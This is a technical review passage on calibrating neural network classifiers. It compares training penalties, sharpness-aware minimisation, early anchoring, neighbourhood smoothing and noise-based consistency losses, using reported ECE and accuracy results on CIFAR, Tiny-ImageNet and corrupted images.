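When a network has little overconfidence to offset, the bias causes miscalibration. Horowitz and Gal trained a small fully connected network on two tabular datasets, Covertype and Jannis. With cross-entropy, ECE was 1.1% and 1.5%, respectively. Focal loss raised it to 14.3% and 14.4% and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on each dataset.

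### Penalties that tie confidence to accuracy

A more direct approach is to measure miscalibration on each batch of training examples and add it to the loss. ECE itself won't work for this because its bins have hard edges. A small change in confidence usually leaves an answer in the same bin, so the gradient doesn't reflect the effect of moving answers between bins.

MMCE (maximum mean calibration error), which Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain introduced in 2018, has no bins. If $c_i$ is the confidence of answer $i$ and $a_i$ is 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, then

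$$\text{MMCE}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}(c_i-a_i)(c_j-a_j)\,k(c_i,c_j)$$

The weight $k$ is 1 for two answers with equal confidence and decreases as their confidences move apart. If every answer in a batch has confidence 0.9 and half are right, MMCE is 0.4, the gap between confidence and accuracy. MMCE resembles rankECE but compares all pairs of answers, not just neighbours in a sorted list.

In 2021 Karandikar, Cain and colleagues, in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*, kept the bins but blurred their edges. Each answer belongs partly to every bin, with a share that depends on its distance from the bin's centre $\xi_j$:

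$$u_j(c) = \frac{\exp\left(-(c-\xi_j)^2/T\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(-(c-\xi_m)^2/T\right)}$$

Soft-binned ECE divides each answer among several bins instead of counting it in only one, so it changes smoothly with confidence and gradient descent can lower it. The parameter $T$ controls how widely each answer is spread and is unrelated to temperature scaling. With 15 bins and $T = 0.01$, an answer with confidence 0.88 belongs 38% to its own bin, 31% to the bin below and 18% to the bin above. With $T = 0.0001$, it belongs almost entirely to its own bin.

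The same paper revises an older penalty, AvUC, which is lower when a network is certain of its right answers and uncertain of its wrong ones. Karandikar and colleagues found that ordinary networks trained with AvUC were poorly calibrated. One likely reason was that a network could lower the penalty by becoming even more confident in wrong answers it was already certain of, an incentive that their soft version removes.

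MDCA, a penalty by Hebbalaguppe and colleagues from 2022, compares average probabilities with class frequencies:

$$L_{\text{MDCA}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_{ik} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_{ik}\right|$$

If half the retinas in a batch are healthy and the average predicted probability of "healthy" is 0.58, the gap for that class is 0.08. However, the penalty can miss substantial overconfidence. If a network classifies 100 healthy and 100 diseased retinas with full certainty and gets 75 of each right, it predicts "healthy" 100 times. This matches the number of healthy retinas, so the penalty is zero even though the network is overconfident by 0.25.

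The multiclass confidence–certainty loss by Kugathasan and Khan has a similar form:

$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bar{p}_{ik} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_{ik}\right|$$

$\bar{p}_{ik}$ is the average probability and $g_{ik}$ is the certainty, both computed over the repeated runs described earlier. The penalty gives the network a target to match even when it answers every training example correctly. But if noise barely changes the network's internal signals, as happened with most of the satellite encoders, certainty could stay high while accuracy collapses.

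Memorised data is also a problem for MMCE and soft-binned ECE, because once a network classifies every training image correctly, the confidence that minimises either penalty is 1. Both penalties then push the network towards the overconfidence they are meant to prevent. Karandikar and colleagues address this with a procedure they call interleaved training, and report that their penalties still lower test ECE when cross-entropy training reaches perfect accuracy on the training set.

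### The 2021 result and a later test

On CIFAR-100, the soft penalties cut ECE by 82% compared with cross-entropy and by 70% compared with cross-entropy after recalibration. Accuracy fell by 0.7% in relative terms, or about half a percentage point for a network with 75% accuracy. Of the penalties Karandikar and colleagues compared, soft AvUC had the largest effect.

"Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks" also tested models on corrupted images and concluded that objectives designed for calibration gave better uncertainty estimates than cross-entropy with temperature scaling. The paper attributed this advantage to that type of objective as a whole, and its own penalties were not always the best of them. Part of the benefit was available without retraining, because fitting the temperature to soft-binned ECE instead of cross-entropy lowered ECE further, particularly under strong corruption.

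Five years later, Horowitz and Gal tested soft AvUC and did not find the large effect. On CIFAR-100, the ECE of a ResNet-50 was 5.83% with the penalty and 5.90% without it. The ECE of a wider network, WideResNet-28-10, was 7.03% with the penalty and 8.19% without it.

The two results don't strictly contradict each other. Horowitz and Gal used batches of 128 images where Karandikar and colleagues used 512, and a penalty computed on each batch may depend on batch size. Horowitz and Gal also chose every method's settings by negative log-likelihood on held-out images. If a strong penalty lowers ECE but worsens that score, this rule will select a weak penalty. An 82% reduction in ECE may well be achievable, but only by tuning for calibration error and accepting any harm to the probabilities in other respects.

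### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation leaves the classification loss alone and changes how training searches for weights. It looks for weights $\theta$ that have a low loss even after the worst small disturbance $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\varepsilon\|\le\rho} L(\theta+\varepsilon)$$

In practice, each step first moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Each step takes considerably more computation because it requires an extra gradient.

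Tan and colleagues connect this to entropy regularisation. Let $p$ be the probability of the labelled class and $\tilde{p}$ the same probability after the disturbance. Under a condition on the curvature of the loss, they prove that $\tilde{p}$ is smaller than $p$ and that the disturbed loss satisfies

$$\tilde{\ell} \ge \ell - \lambda H(p) + H(\tilde{p}), \qquad \lambda = \frac{1-\tilde{p}}{1-p}$$

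where $H$ is now the entropy of the two outcomes "labelled class" and "any other class". If the disturbance lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.90, then $\lambda = 2$, so the entropy of the undisturbed prediction gets twice the weight. This suggests that training pulls probabilities away from 1. It doesn't prove it, because the right-hand side is only a lower bound, and lowering a quantity doesn't necessarily lower its lower bound.

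Tan and colleagues trained a PyramidNet (a large convolutional network) on CIFAR-100. Its average confidence was close to its accuracy with sharpness-aware minimisation, but far above it with ordinary training. They also report that calibration remained good under several kinds of image corruption, and that CSAM, a variant designed to improve calibration, did even better.

### Early uncertainty anchoring

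Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* that networks are often best calibrated partway through training. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, ECE on held-out images was lowest after about 60 of 200 passes through the training set (epochs). Further training improved accuracy slightly but made calibration much worse.

Stopping at epoch 60 would lose the accuracy gained by training longer, so the method, EUA-Cal, saves a copy of the early network and uses it as a reference. One penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the early network's predictions $p^{\text{early}}$ to the current ones. A second penalty is the divergence from a distribution $q$ to the current predictions, where $q$ depends on how close each image is to the typical image of each class in the early network's internal representation.

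The combined loss is easier to understand after a little algebra. A Kullback–Leibler divergence from a fixed distribution differs from cross-entropy only by a constant, so with penalty weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the whole objective amounts to cross-entropy with the target

$$t = \frac{y + \alpha\,p^{\text{early}} + \beta\,q}{1+\alpha+\beta}$$

This is label smoothing with a different amount of smoothing for each image, whereas ordinary label smoothing uses the same amount for all of them. When both weights are 0.2, an image whose labelled class got 0.6 from the early network and 0.7 from the second distribution has a target of 0.90 for that class. For an easy image, where the two probabilities are 0.99 and 0.98, the target is 0.996.

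Xie and colleagues compared it with a dozen other methods. These results are for a ResNet-50 on clean test images. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of photographs at 64 by 64 pixels.

| Objective | CIFAR-10 accuracy / ECE (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy / ECE (%) | Tiny-ImageNet accuracy / ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 94.57 / 3.36 | 76.75 / 9.19 | 64.45 / 5.54 |
| Label smoothing | 94.78 / 3.74 | 76.77 / 3.96 | 63.58 / 3.78 |
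| Focal loss | 94.40 / 1.81 | 75.88 / 1.77 | 62.94 / 1.57 |
| CSAM | 95.36 / 1.04 | 78.82 / 1.40 | 66.54 / 6.10 |
| EUA-Cal | 94.63 / 0.54 | 77.66 / 1.28 | 65.31 / 1.38 |

EUA-Cal had the lowest ECE in all three tests and lost no accuracy. On a Vision Transformer (ViT-B/32), it lowered ECE on CIFAR-100 from 9.56% to 0.89%, while accuracy went from 87.61% to 87.54%. The early reference seems to matter, since the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 was 6.24% when Xie and colleagues anchored it to a later network instead.

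The table is also an independent test of CSAM, which had the highest accuracy of these five objectives on all three datasets. Its calibration was less reliable, with higher ECE than cross-entropy on Tiny-ImageNet and on CIFAR-10 with another architecture, DenseNet-121 (4.33% against 2.92% for the latter).

None of these comparisons includes cross-entropy with a fitted temperature. On clean images that baseline would probably come close to EUA-Cal. In Horowitz and Gal's experiments with the same architecture, temperature scaling lowered the ECE of a cross-entropy network from 2.46% to 0.64% on CIFAR-10 and from 5.90% to 1.61% on CIFAR-100. The comparison is rough because training details differ between the two papers, but the remaining gap between temperature scaling and EUA-Cal is a few tenths of a percentage point.

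Xie and colleagues plot ECE on noisy images at each of the five corruption severities in CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. EUA-Cal was better calibrated than most of the other methods at every severity, whereas on clean images it was better calibrated than all of them. The plots include no temperature-scaled baseline, so they can't show whether the anchor did more than lower confidence.

### Neighbourhood smoothing

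The method by Horowitz and Gal, NeSCal, penalises disagreement between images that the network itself treats as similar. After a period of ordinary training, it links each training image to the ten nearest ones in the network's internal representation. From then on it adds a penalty to cross-entropy:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \cdot \text{average over links of } \text{JS}(p_i \,\|\, p_j)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how much two distributions differ. In the version used here, it ranges from 0 to 1. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero by the end of training. On CIFAR images, the penalty adds less than 1% to training time.

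Horowitz and Gal work out when averaging two neighbours' confidences helps. Let $a_i$ and $a_j$ be the true chances that the two answers are right, and $e_i$ and $e_j$ the amounts by which the confidences are too high. Provided both images keep the same predicted class, averaging lowers the expected squared error if and only if

$$(a_i-a_j)^2 < \mathbb{E}\left[(e_i-e_j)^2\right]$$

Suppose two neighbouring inputs have true chances of 0.8 and 0.7 and confidences of 0.95 and 0.65. Averaging moves both confidences to 0.80, and the total squared error falls from 0.025 to 0.010. But if both confidences are too high by 0.15, at 0.95 and 0.85, averaging moves them to 0.90 and the error rises from 0.045 to 0.050. Neighbourhood smoothing can remove errors that differ between neighbours but not overconfidence that they share. Temperature scaling is suited to correcting shared overconfidence, so the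 two methods should work well together.

A control experiment suggests that NeSCal's benefit depends on linking neighbouring images. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50, negative log-likelihood was 0.878 with cross-entropy and 0.803 with NeSCal. When Horowitz and Gal linked images at random instead and matched the size of the penalty, it was 0.879, so smoothing alone did not improve it.

### Gains under corruption

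Horowitz and Gal tuned eight objectives by the same rule and tested each on clean and corrupted images. The table gives their results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. The last two columns are averages over 15 corruption types and all five severities.

| Objective | Clean accuracy (%) | Clean ECE (%) | Clean ECE after temperature scaling (%) | Corrupted accuracy (%) | Corrupted ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
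| Cross-entropy | 75.29 | 5.90 | 1.61 | 47.60 | 21.36 |
| Label smoothing | 75.18 | 1.39 | 2.52 | 47.44 | 16.48 |
| Focal loss | 76.41 | 2.73 | 2.08 | 47.76 | 12.83 |
| MMCE | 75.04 | 6.02 | 1.81 | 47.26 | 21.44 |
| MDCA | 75.02 | 6.08 | 1.68 | 47.26 | 21.53 |
| Soft AvUC | 75.36 | 5.83 | 1.88 | 47.47 | 21.18 |
| NeSCal | 77.19 | 3.95 | 1.63 | 49.26 | 18.58 |

On clean images, temperature scaling brings cross-entropy's ECE below that of every other objective, with or without scaling, except label smoothing without scaling. Cross-entropy's advantage over NeSCal is too small to be meaningful.

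Focal loss had by far the lowest ECE on corrupted images. If nearly all the error there was overconfidence, mean confidence is accuracy plus ECE, which gives about 69% for cross-entropy, 64% for label smoothing, 61% for focal loss and 68% for NeSCal. Focal loss and label smoothing had almost the same accuracy on corrupted images as cross-entropy, so they helped by lowering confidence. NeSCal lowered confidence by only about one point and gained 1.7 points of accuracy.

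The three methods are much closer in negative log-likelihood, which improves with both. The values were 2.42 for focal loss, 2.44 for NeSCal and 2.45 for label smoothing, compared with 2.68 for cross-entropy.

Much of NeSCal's advantage over cross-entropy was already present on clean images, where it lowered ECE by 2.0 points, compared with 2.8 points on corrupted images. With the wider network, the gains were 3.6 points on clean images and 6.5 on corrupted ones, so corruption raised ECE by 2.9 points less with NeSCal than with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, NeSCal had no advantage under corruption (15.99% against 15.89%).

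Whether focal loss protects against noise depends on whether its clean error of 2.73% was underconfidence or overconfidence, which ECE does not distinguish. If it was underconfidence, as the table of minimisers would suggest, then confidence shifted relative to accuracy by 15.6 points between clean and corrupted images, compared with 15.5 points for cross-entropy. In that case focal loss only started from lower confidence and gave no protection against the noise itself. If the clean error was overconfidence, the shift was 10.1 points, which would be a real improvement.

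These results again lack a comparison with cross-entropy using a temperature fitted on clean images and then applied to corrupted ones. The temperature removes most of the 5.9 points of overconfidence on clean images, and it should lower confidence at least as much on corrupted images, where more answers have moderate confidence. That would reduce the corrupted ECE from 21.4% to roughly 15.5% or less. Label smoothing and NeSCal would then have no advantage over the scaled baseline unless they also had a fitted temperature, and focal loss would keep at most part of its lead.

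The effects of these losses depend on the dataset. MMCE made no difference on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 it cut the same architecture's ECE on corrupted inputs from 15.89% to 8.80%, while lowering clean accuracy by about half a point. Focal loss raised clean accuracy by a point on CIFAR-100 and lowered it by two on Tiny-ImageNet.

### Are these networks harder to recalibrate?

Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021) objected to penalising confident outputs at all. According to Tan and colleagues' summary, they argued that doing so may make later recalibration less effective.

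For example, suppose 99% of classifications are correct in one group of images and 87% in another. A network trained with cross-entropy gives the groups confidences of 0.999 and 0.97. Both are too high, but a temperature of 1.6 lowers them to 0.987 and 0.898, close to the true accuracies. A network trained with a strong penalty might give both groups a confidence of 0.93. Its ECE is zero if the groups are equally large, but no temperature can make the two groups' confidences differ again.

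Horowitz and Gal's data support the objection for label smoothing on images. After temperature scaling, networks trained with label smoothing had worse negative log-likelihood than those trained with cross-entropy in all five image tests. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50, scaling raised the label-smoothed network's ECE from 1.39% to 2.52%, because the temperature is fitted to minimise cross-entropy, not ECE. More flexible recalibration lowered the ECE to 1.42% but hardly changed the negative log-likelihood, which was 0.894, compared with 0.849 for the temperature-scaled network trained with cross-entropy.

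The evidence on focal loss is mixed. Its ECE after scaling was higher than that of cross-entropy in most of the tests. The difference was small on images (for example, 2.08% against 1.61% on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50) and larger on tabular data (for example, 2.90% against 1.27% on Covertype and 5.58% against 0.93% on Jannis). But its negative log-likelihood after scaling was better in all four CIFAR tests, though only slightly in some, so focal loss did not remove more information than it added there.

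The objection doesn't seem to apply to some other objectives. NeSCal had a lower negative log-likelihood than cross-entropy after scaling in all 11 reported tests, including those on text and tabular data. It also ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably. With the wider network on CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 0.883 for NeSCal, 0.877 for cross-entropy, 0.874 for label smoothing and 0.869 for focal loss. EUA-Cal ought to do well for a similar reason, since its targets preserve differences between easy and hard images, but Xie and colleagues didn't test it with a fitted temperature. Karandikar and colleagues recalibrated their networks after training and still found large benefits from the penalties.

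Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*, acknowledge that calibration methods often weaken the separation between right and wrong answers, and try to restore it. They first train the internal representation to pull images of the same class together, then freeze it and train a classifier on top with a calibration loss. On a version of CIFAR-100 with very unequal class sizes, label smoothing alone had an AUC of 92.1%, against 94.0% for cross-entropy, and adding the representation training raised it to 96.7%. Accuracy also rose by 11 points, so better separation was only part of the change. On the ordinary CIFAR-100, label smoothing alone barely lowered the AUC (98.30%, against 98.34% for cross-entropy).

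### How much the baselines vary

Training models with the same architecture, data and schedule can narrow down the causes of a difference in calibration in a way that comparing finished models can't. If the difference holds across several random seeds, it comes from the objective or its tuning, but these two are hard to separate.

Three of the 2026 papers report results for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 with label smoothing. Its clean ECE was 1.39% for Horowitz and Gal, 3.96% for Xie and colleagues, and 11.02% for Hebbalaguppe and colleagues. This spread is larger than most of the improvements the papers report for their own methods. Cross-entropy with temperature scaling also varied widely, from 1.61% for Horowitz and Gal to 8.00% for Hebbalaguppe and colleagues, whose baseline is therefore much easier to beat. Their fitted temperature made calibration worse, since the ECE without it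 was 5.95%.

Some of the variation comes from seemingly minor choices in tuning and model selection. Xie and colleagues fixed the smoothing strength at 0.05, while Horowitz and Gal tuned theirs. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues kept the version of each network with the best accuracy, and Horowitz and Gal kept the one with the best negative log-likelihood. The selection criterion can change a method's reported ECE considerably. When Horowitz and Gal selected NeSCal by ECE instead, its ECE on CIFAR-100 fell from 3.95% to 2.47%, but its negative log-likelihood rose from 0.803 to 0.871.

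Horowitz and Gal's comparison is the fairest of these because the methods shared a tuning rule. However, they too were testing a method of their own, and they ran MDCA without the focal loss or label smoothing that the original MDCA paper combined it with.

Most of the detailed evidence also comes from small images and from networks that ordinary training leaves overconfident. Karandikar et al. and Tan et al. included ImageNet, but not newer models, such as ConvNeXt, that start out underconfident. A loss that lowers confidence further would raise the ECE of these models on clean photographs.

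## Experiments with training on noise and matching clean and noisy outputs

The objectives in the previous section use only clean training images. Other methods alter the training inputs, and some also penalise a network for giving different outputs for a clean image and an altered copy of it. These methods can lower confidence, and may also make the network more accurate on damaged images. The main risk is that the network learns to handle only the kinds of damage it has seen.

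### Where to add the noise

In *Navigating Noise* (2023), Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues compared many kinds of training noise. They altered the inputs by adding Gaussian noise, by randomly cropping and mirroring images, or by applying AugMix, which blends several distorted versions of an image. They also softened the labels (label smoothing), altered inputs and labels together (mixup), and perturbed the network's activations, weights or gradients.

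They first tuned the learning rate and weight decay of a network trained without noise. They then ran up to 50 trials for each kind of noise, kept the settings with the lowest negative log-likelihood on held-out clean images, and used them to train with three random seeds. The corrupted test sets covered 19 corruption types at five severities. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Noise in training | CIFAR-10 ECE, clean | CIFAR-10 ECE, corrupted | Tiny-ImageNet ECE, clean | Tiny-ImageNet ECE, corrupted | Tiny-ImageNet accuracy, corrupted |
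|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.02 | 16.40 | 16.43 | 10.11 | 24.35 |
| Inputs: Gaussian | 4.22 | 16.65 | 15.96 | 10.15 | 24.88 |
| Inputs: crops and mirroring | 1.92 | 15.91 | 6.49 | 11.46 | 32.27 |
| Inputs: AugMix | 1.18 | 6.27 | 4.87 | 15.78 | 38.42 |
| Labels: label smoothing | 5.11 | 9.46 | 29.45 | 16.62 | 26.04 |
| Inputs and labels: mixup | 5.41 | 7.31 | 16.33 | 10.26 | 24.67 |
| Internal signals: dropout | 4.48 | 18.85 | 10.31 | 20.13 | 30.68 |
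| Weights: Gaussian | 6.48 | 21.54 | 14.95 | 9.98 | 24.29 |
| Gradients: Gaussian | 6.03 | 18.79 | 23.56 | 34.33 | 19.85 |

Both AugMix and simple cropping with mirroring lowered ECE on clean images in all four datasets. On corrupted images, they lowered ECE for CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) but raised it for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. For example, AugMix raised ECE on corrupted CIFAR-100 images from 7.43% to 11.38%.

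These increases make AugMix look worse than it is. The Tiny-ImageNet network trained without noise was probably underconfident on clean images. Its ECE fell under corruption, and label smoothing, which lowers confidence, made its clean ECE much worse. Corruption therefore happened to bring its confidence closer to its accuracy. AugMix removed most of the calibration error on clean images, leaving little underconfidence to offset the effect of corruption. It also raised accuracy on corrupted images by 14 points and improved their negative log-likelihood from 3.90 to 3.14. Most users would be better off with the AugMix network, but they shouldn't assume its confidence on corrupted images is accurate.

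Adding Gaussian noise to the inputs made almost no difference. One likely reason is that tuning used only clean images, so nothing in the search favored strong noise. Adding noise to the weights or gradients made calibration worse on both clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Camuto and colleagues had found a large benefit from noise in every layer, but their network started with an ECE of 0.27 on clean images, compared with 0.04 here, and had much more overconfidence to remove.

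Good calibration on clean images was also a poor predictor of good calibration on corrupted ones. Ferianc and colleagues ranked the kinds of noise by accuracy and by ECE, on both clean and corrupted images. They compared the clean and corrupted rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Over the four image datasets, tau averaged 0.86 for accuracy and 0.50 for ECE, with an ECE value of only 0.12 on Tiny-ImageNet.

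The best noise also depends on the type of data. On Adult, a table of census records, dropout and random perturbations of all the weights roughly halved ECE on noisy test inputs. Ferianc and colleagues tested text models only on clean inputs because they lacked a suitable way to corrupt sentences.

### Mixup

Mixup trains a network on blends of two examples. It draws a random number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and applies the same proportions to the images and their labels:

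$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)x', \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y + (1-\lambda)y'$$

If $\lambda = 0.7$, mixup blends a healthy retina and a severely diseased one into a double exposure with a target of 0.7 for healthy and 0.3 for severe disease. Unlike label smoothing, mixup softens the target to match something visible in the image, so the network is trained to give intermediate probabilities to inputs that lie between classes. It is uncertain whether this carries over to noise, since a grainy photograph doesn't look much like a double exposure.

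On CIFAR-10, mixup cut ECE on corrupted images from 16.40% to 7.31%, although ECE on clean images was slightly higher than without mixup and varied widely between seeds. Adding ECE to accuracy, as before, suggests that mixup lowered mean confidence on corrupted images from about 84% to 79%. Accuracy rose from 68% to 72%, so lower confidence and higher accuracy contributed about equally to the drop in ECE. AugMix raised accuracy by almost 14 points and, by the same calculation, mean confidence by about three.

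Mixup worked even better on SVHN, where ECE fell from 13.10% to 2.81% on clean images and from 15.59% to 3.49% on corrupted ones, but it had no effect on Tiny-ImageNet.

### How a matching penalty works

Mixup leaves it to the network to work out how its outputs for related inputs should compare. A consistency loss specifies this directly. For each training image, the method

1. makes one or more altered copies;
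2. runs the original and the copies through the same network;
3. measures how far apart the resulting probabilities are;
4. adds this distance, multiplied by a weight, to the ordinary cross-entropy on the original image.

Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis (2021), in *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, introduce a simple version called DiGN. Each copy receives Gaussian noise $\delta$ whose standard deviation $\sigma$ is itself random, anywhere from zero to a maximum $\sigma_{\max}$, so that the network can't specialise in one noise level. The loss is

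$$L = -\ln p_y(x) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\sigma,\delta}\,D\bigl(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\bigr), \qquad D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. (For weak noise, the penalty approximately limits how fast the outputs change with the input, much like the hidden penalty described earlier.)

Suppose a network with two classes gives a diseased retina a probability of 0.9 for disease, and a grainy copy of it 0.6. The divergence is

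$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4}=0.365-0.139=0.226$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$, the weight DiGN used on CIFAR-10, the penalty is 0.045, compared with a cross-entropy of 0.105 for the clean image.

AugMix, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2020, builds its copies from operations such as rotating, shearing and shifting the image or reducing its number of colour levels. It passes the image through several random chains of these operations, averages the results with random weights, and blends the average with the original:

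$$A(x) = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,C_i(x)$$

Here $C_i$ is one chain of operations, and $m$ and the $w_i$ are random proportions. The full method makes two such copies and compares all three outputs with their average $\bar{p}$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$L = -\ln p_y(x) + \lambda\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}\Bigl[D(p\,\|\,\bar{p})+D(p_{1}\,\|\,\bar{p})+D(p_{2}\,\|\,\bar{p})\Bigr]$$

If both copies of the retina receive 0.6, the average is 0.7 and the divergence is 0.054. The usual weight of 12 makes the penalty 0.65, about six times the cross-entropy. AugMix therefore enforces agreement much more strongly than DiGN does. Ferianc and colleagues used AugMix only to alter inputs, so they didn't test this penalty.

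Erichson, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *NoisyMix*, combine mixup, noise and matching. Their method first blends two images and then adds two kinds of random noise, one of which scales with the brightness of each pixel:

$$M(x,x') = (1+\sigma_1\xi_1)\odot\bigl(\lambda x+(1-\lambda)x'\bigr)+\sigma_2\xi_2$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that the multiplication is pixel by pixel. With $\tilde{y}$ for the blended label, $\ell$ for cross-entropy and JS for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the loss is

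$$L = \ell\bigl(p(M(x,x')),\,\tilde{y}\bigr)+\gamma\,\text{JS}\bigl(p(M(x,x')),\;p(M(A(x),A(x')))\bigr)$$

NoisyMix trains the network to predict the right proportions of two images in a noisy blend, and to give similar outputs when the blend is made from AugMix versions of the same images. It also blends and adds noise to the signals in hidden layers.

### Altered images matter more than the penalty

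Each of these methods changes the training images and adds a penalty to the loss. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis separated the effects of these two changes by also training a network on images with Gaussian noise using the ordinary loss. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, in percent. The noisy test images have impulse, shot or speckle noise.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Clean ECE | Noisy ECE |
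|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.8 | 30.6 | 7.0 | 31.5 |
| Gaussian noise, no penalty | 67.8 | 65.5 | 10.3 | 10.8 |
| DiGN | 72.8 | 68.4 | 5.4 | 7.8 |
| AugMix | 76.4 | 57.0 | 2.1 | 15.7 |
| AugMax | 75.5 | 56.2 | 15.3 | 8.3 |
| TRADES | 61.4 | 50.8 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

Without the penalty, training on noise removed about two thirds of the ECE on noisy images but lowered clean accuracy by eight points. Adding the penalty lowered noisy ECE by another three points and recovered five of the eight points of clean accuracy. This recovery makes sense because DiGN applies the labels only to clean images, so the network doesn't have to fit the correct label to every noisy copy.

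Erichson and colleagues found a similar split in accuracy gains, using a wide residual network on CIFAR-100. AugMix's altered images alone raised accuracy on corrupted images from 47.4% to 64.0%, and adding the matching penalty raised it to 66.9%. Removing only the penalty from NoisyMix lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 68.6%. Matching added about three points in each comparison, about the same as Wang, Huang and colleagues found for their penalty on differences between logits.

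AugMax and TRADES instead search for difficult alterations, and both reached low ECE on noisy images. AugMax looks for the blend of alterations that is hardest for the network, while TRADES matches the output for a clean image to the output for the worst small distortion it can find. AugMax had no measurable overconfidence on clean or noisy images. Its clean ECE of 15.3% was therefore underconfidence, which noise reduced, as it did for the newer ImageNet models described earlier. TRADES had the lowest ECE under noise of all the methods, but it also lost 14 points of clean accuracy, which would make it of little use in a clinic.

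### Can matching preserve unjustified confidence?

As noted earlier, a noisy copy may deserve less confidence than the clean photograph, which is a partly valid objection to matching their outputs.

If the network's outputs for the clean and noisy versions of every image match exactly, its answers also match, so its accuracy and calibration are the same on both. Problems arise when noise changes the network's answer but not its confidence. The penalty discourages this during training. If a clean image gets 0.95 for disease and its noisy copy gets 0.95 for healthy, the divergence is 2.65, more than ten times the value in the earlier example.

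Now suppose noise makes a healthy and a diseased retina look identical. The network has to give both noisy copies the same output $q$, while its clean outputs for disease are 0.05 and 0.95. With $q = 0.95$, one copy has no divergence and the other has 2.65, an average of 1.32. With $q = 0.5$, the average is only 0.49, which is the lowest possible value. More generally, if the clean outputs are held fixed, DiGN's penalty is lowest when the network gives each noisy input $\tilde{x}$ the average clean prediction for all the images it could have come from:

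$$q(\tilde{x})=\mathbb{E}\bigl[p(x)\mid\tilde{x}\bigr]$$

If the clean predictions are the true probabilities, this is the correct probability for the noisy image. So matching can, in principle, train a network to make low-confidence predictions on noisy images.

Real training departs from this ideal in at least three ways. If the network is overconfident on clean images, the penalty makes it overconfident on the noisy copies too. A large network may also have memorised its training photographs and recognise them even when grain hides the disease. It can then match the confident clean output every time without learning that grain makes the diagnosis uncertain, but it can't rely on memory for a new patient. Finally, the argument doesn't cover types of damage that were missing from training.

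AugMix's results on CIFAR-100 fit the last of these concerns, since its operations don't include random pixel noise. Adding ECE to accuracy again gives a rough mean confidence. With AugMix, noise lowered accuracy by 19 points but confidence by only about 6. With ordinary training, it lowered accuracy by 45 points and confidence by about 21. Confidence therefore fell less with AugMix for each point of accuracy lost, but AugMix was still far better calibrated than ordinary training because its accuracy fell much less.

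With training noise that matched the test noise, DiGN reduced ECE on noisy images from 31.5% under ordinary training to 7.8%. Mean confidence rose by 14 points to about 76%, but ECE fell because accuracy rose by 38 points. Without the gain in accuracy, the same rise in confidence would have made calibration much worse.

### Tests that resemble the training noise

Accuracy gains of this size may partly reflect similarity between the training and test noise. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis rightly left Gaussian noise out of their scores, but their scores still include shot and speckle noise, which also scatter random errors across individual pixels. They also chose DiGN's settings for high accuracy on the noise test, which further favours their method.

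The tests on all types of corruption, including blur, weather and digital damage, are harder for DiGN. The table gives the root-mean-square calibration error in percent.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary | AugMix | DiGN | DiGN and AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 20.7 | 2.5 | 10.6 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-18 | 16.1 | 5.1 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 28.6 | 2.7 | 19.2 | 5.5 |
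| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-18 | 11.7 | 10.1 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

AugMix was better calibrated than DiGN in three of the four settings. Combining them gave the highest accuracy on corrupted images in every setting, but clearly improved on AugMix's calibration only for the wide networks. Some of the lowest calibration errors may be partly due to underconfidence and overconfidence cancelling out. On CIFAR-100 with DenseNet-121, AugMix's error was 2.7% over all corruptions but 4.6% on clean images and 7.8% on noise, possibly because underconfidence on mild corruptions offset overconfidence on noise.

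Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis suggest that the two methods complement each other because AugMix mostly deals with coarse changes to an image and DiGN with fine ones. Ferianc and colleagues cite a 2018 finding by Geirhos and colleagues that networks trained on one type of noise could outperform people on that type but not on others.

NoisyMix also has an advantage when the test contains noise. On ImageNet-C, its accuracy was 52.3%, compared with 48.3% for AugMix and 39.2% for ordinary training. When Erichson and colleagues excluded the three noise types from the average, NoisyMix's lead over AugMix shrank from 4.0 points to 1.9. NoisyMix was still much more accurate than ordinary training, and its accuracy on clean images was also slightly higher.

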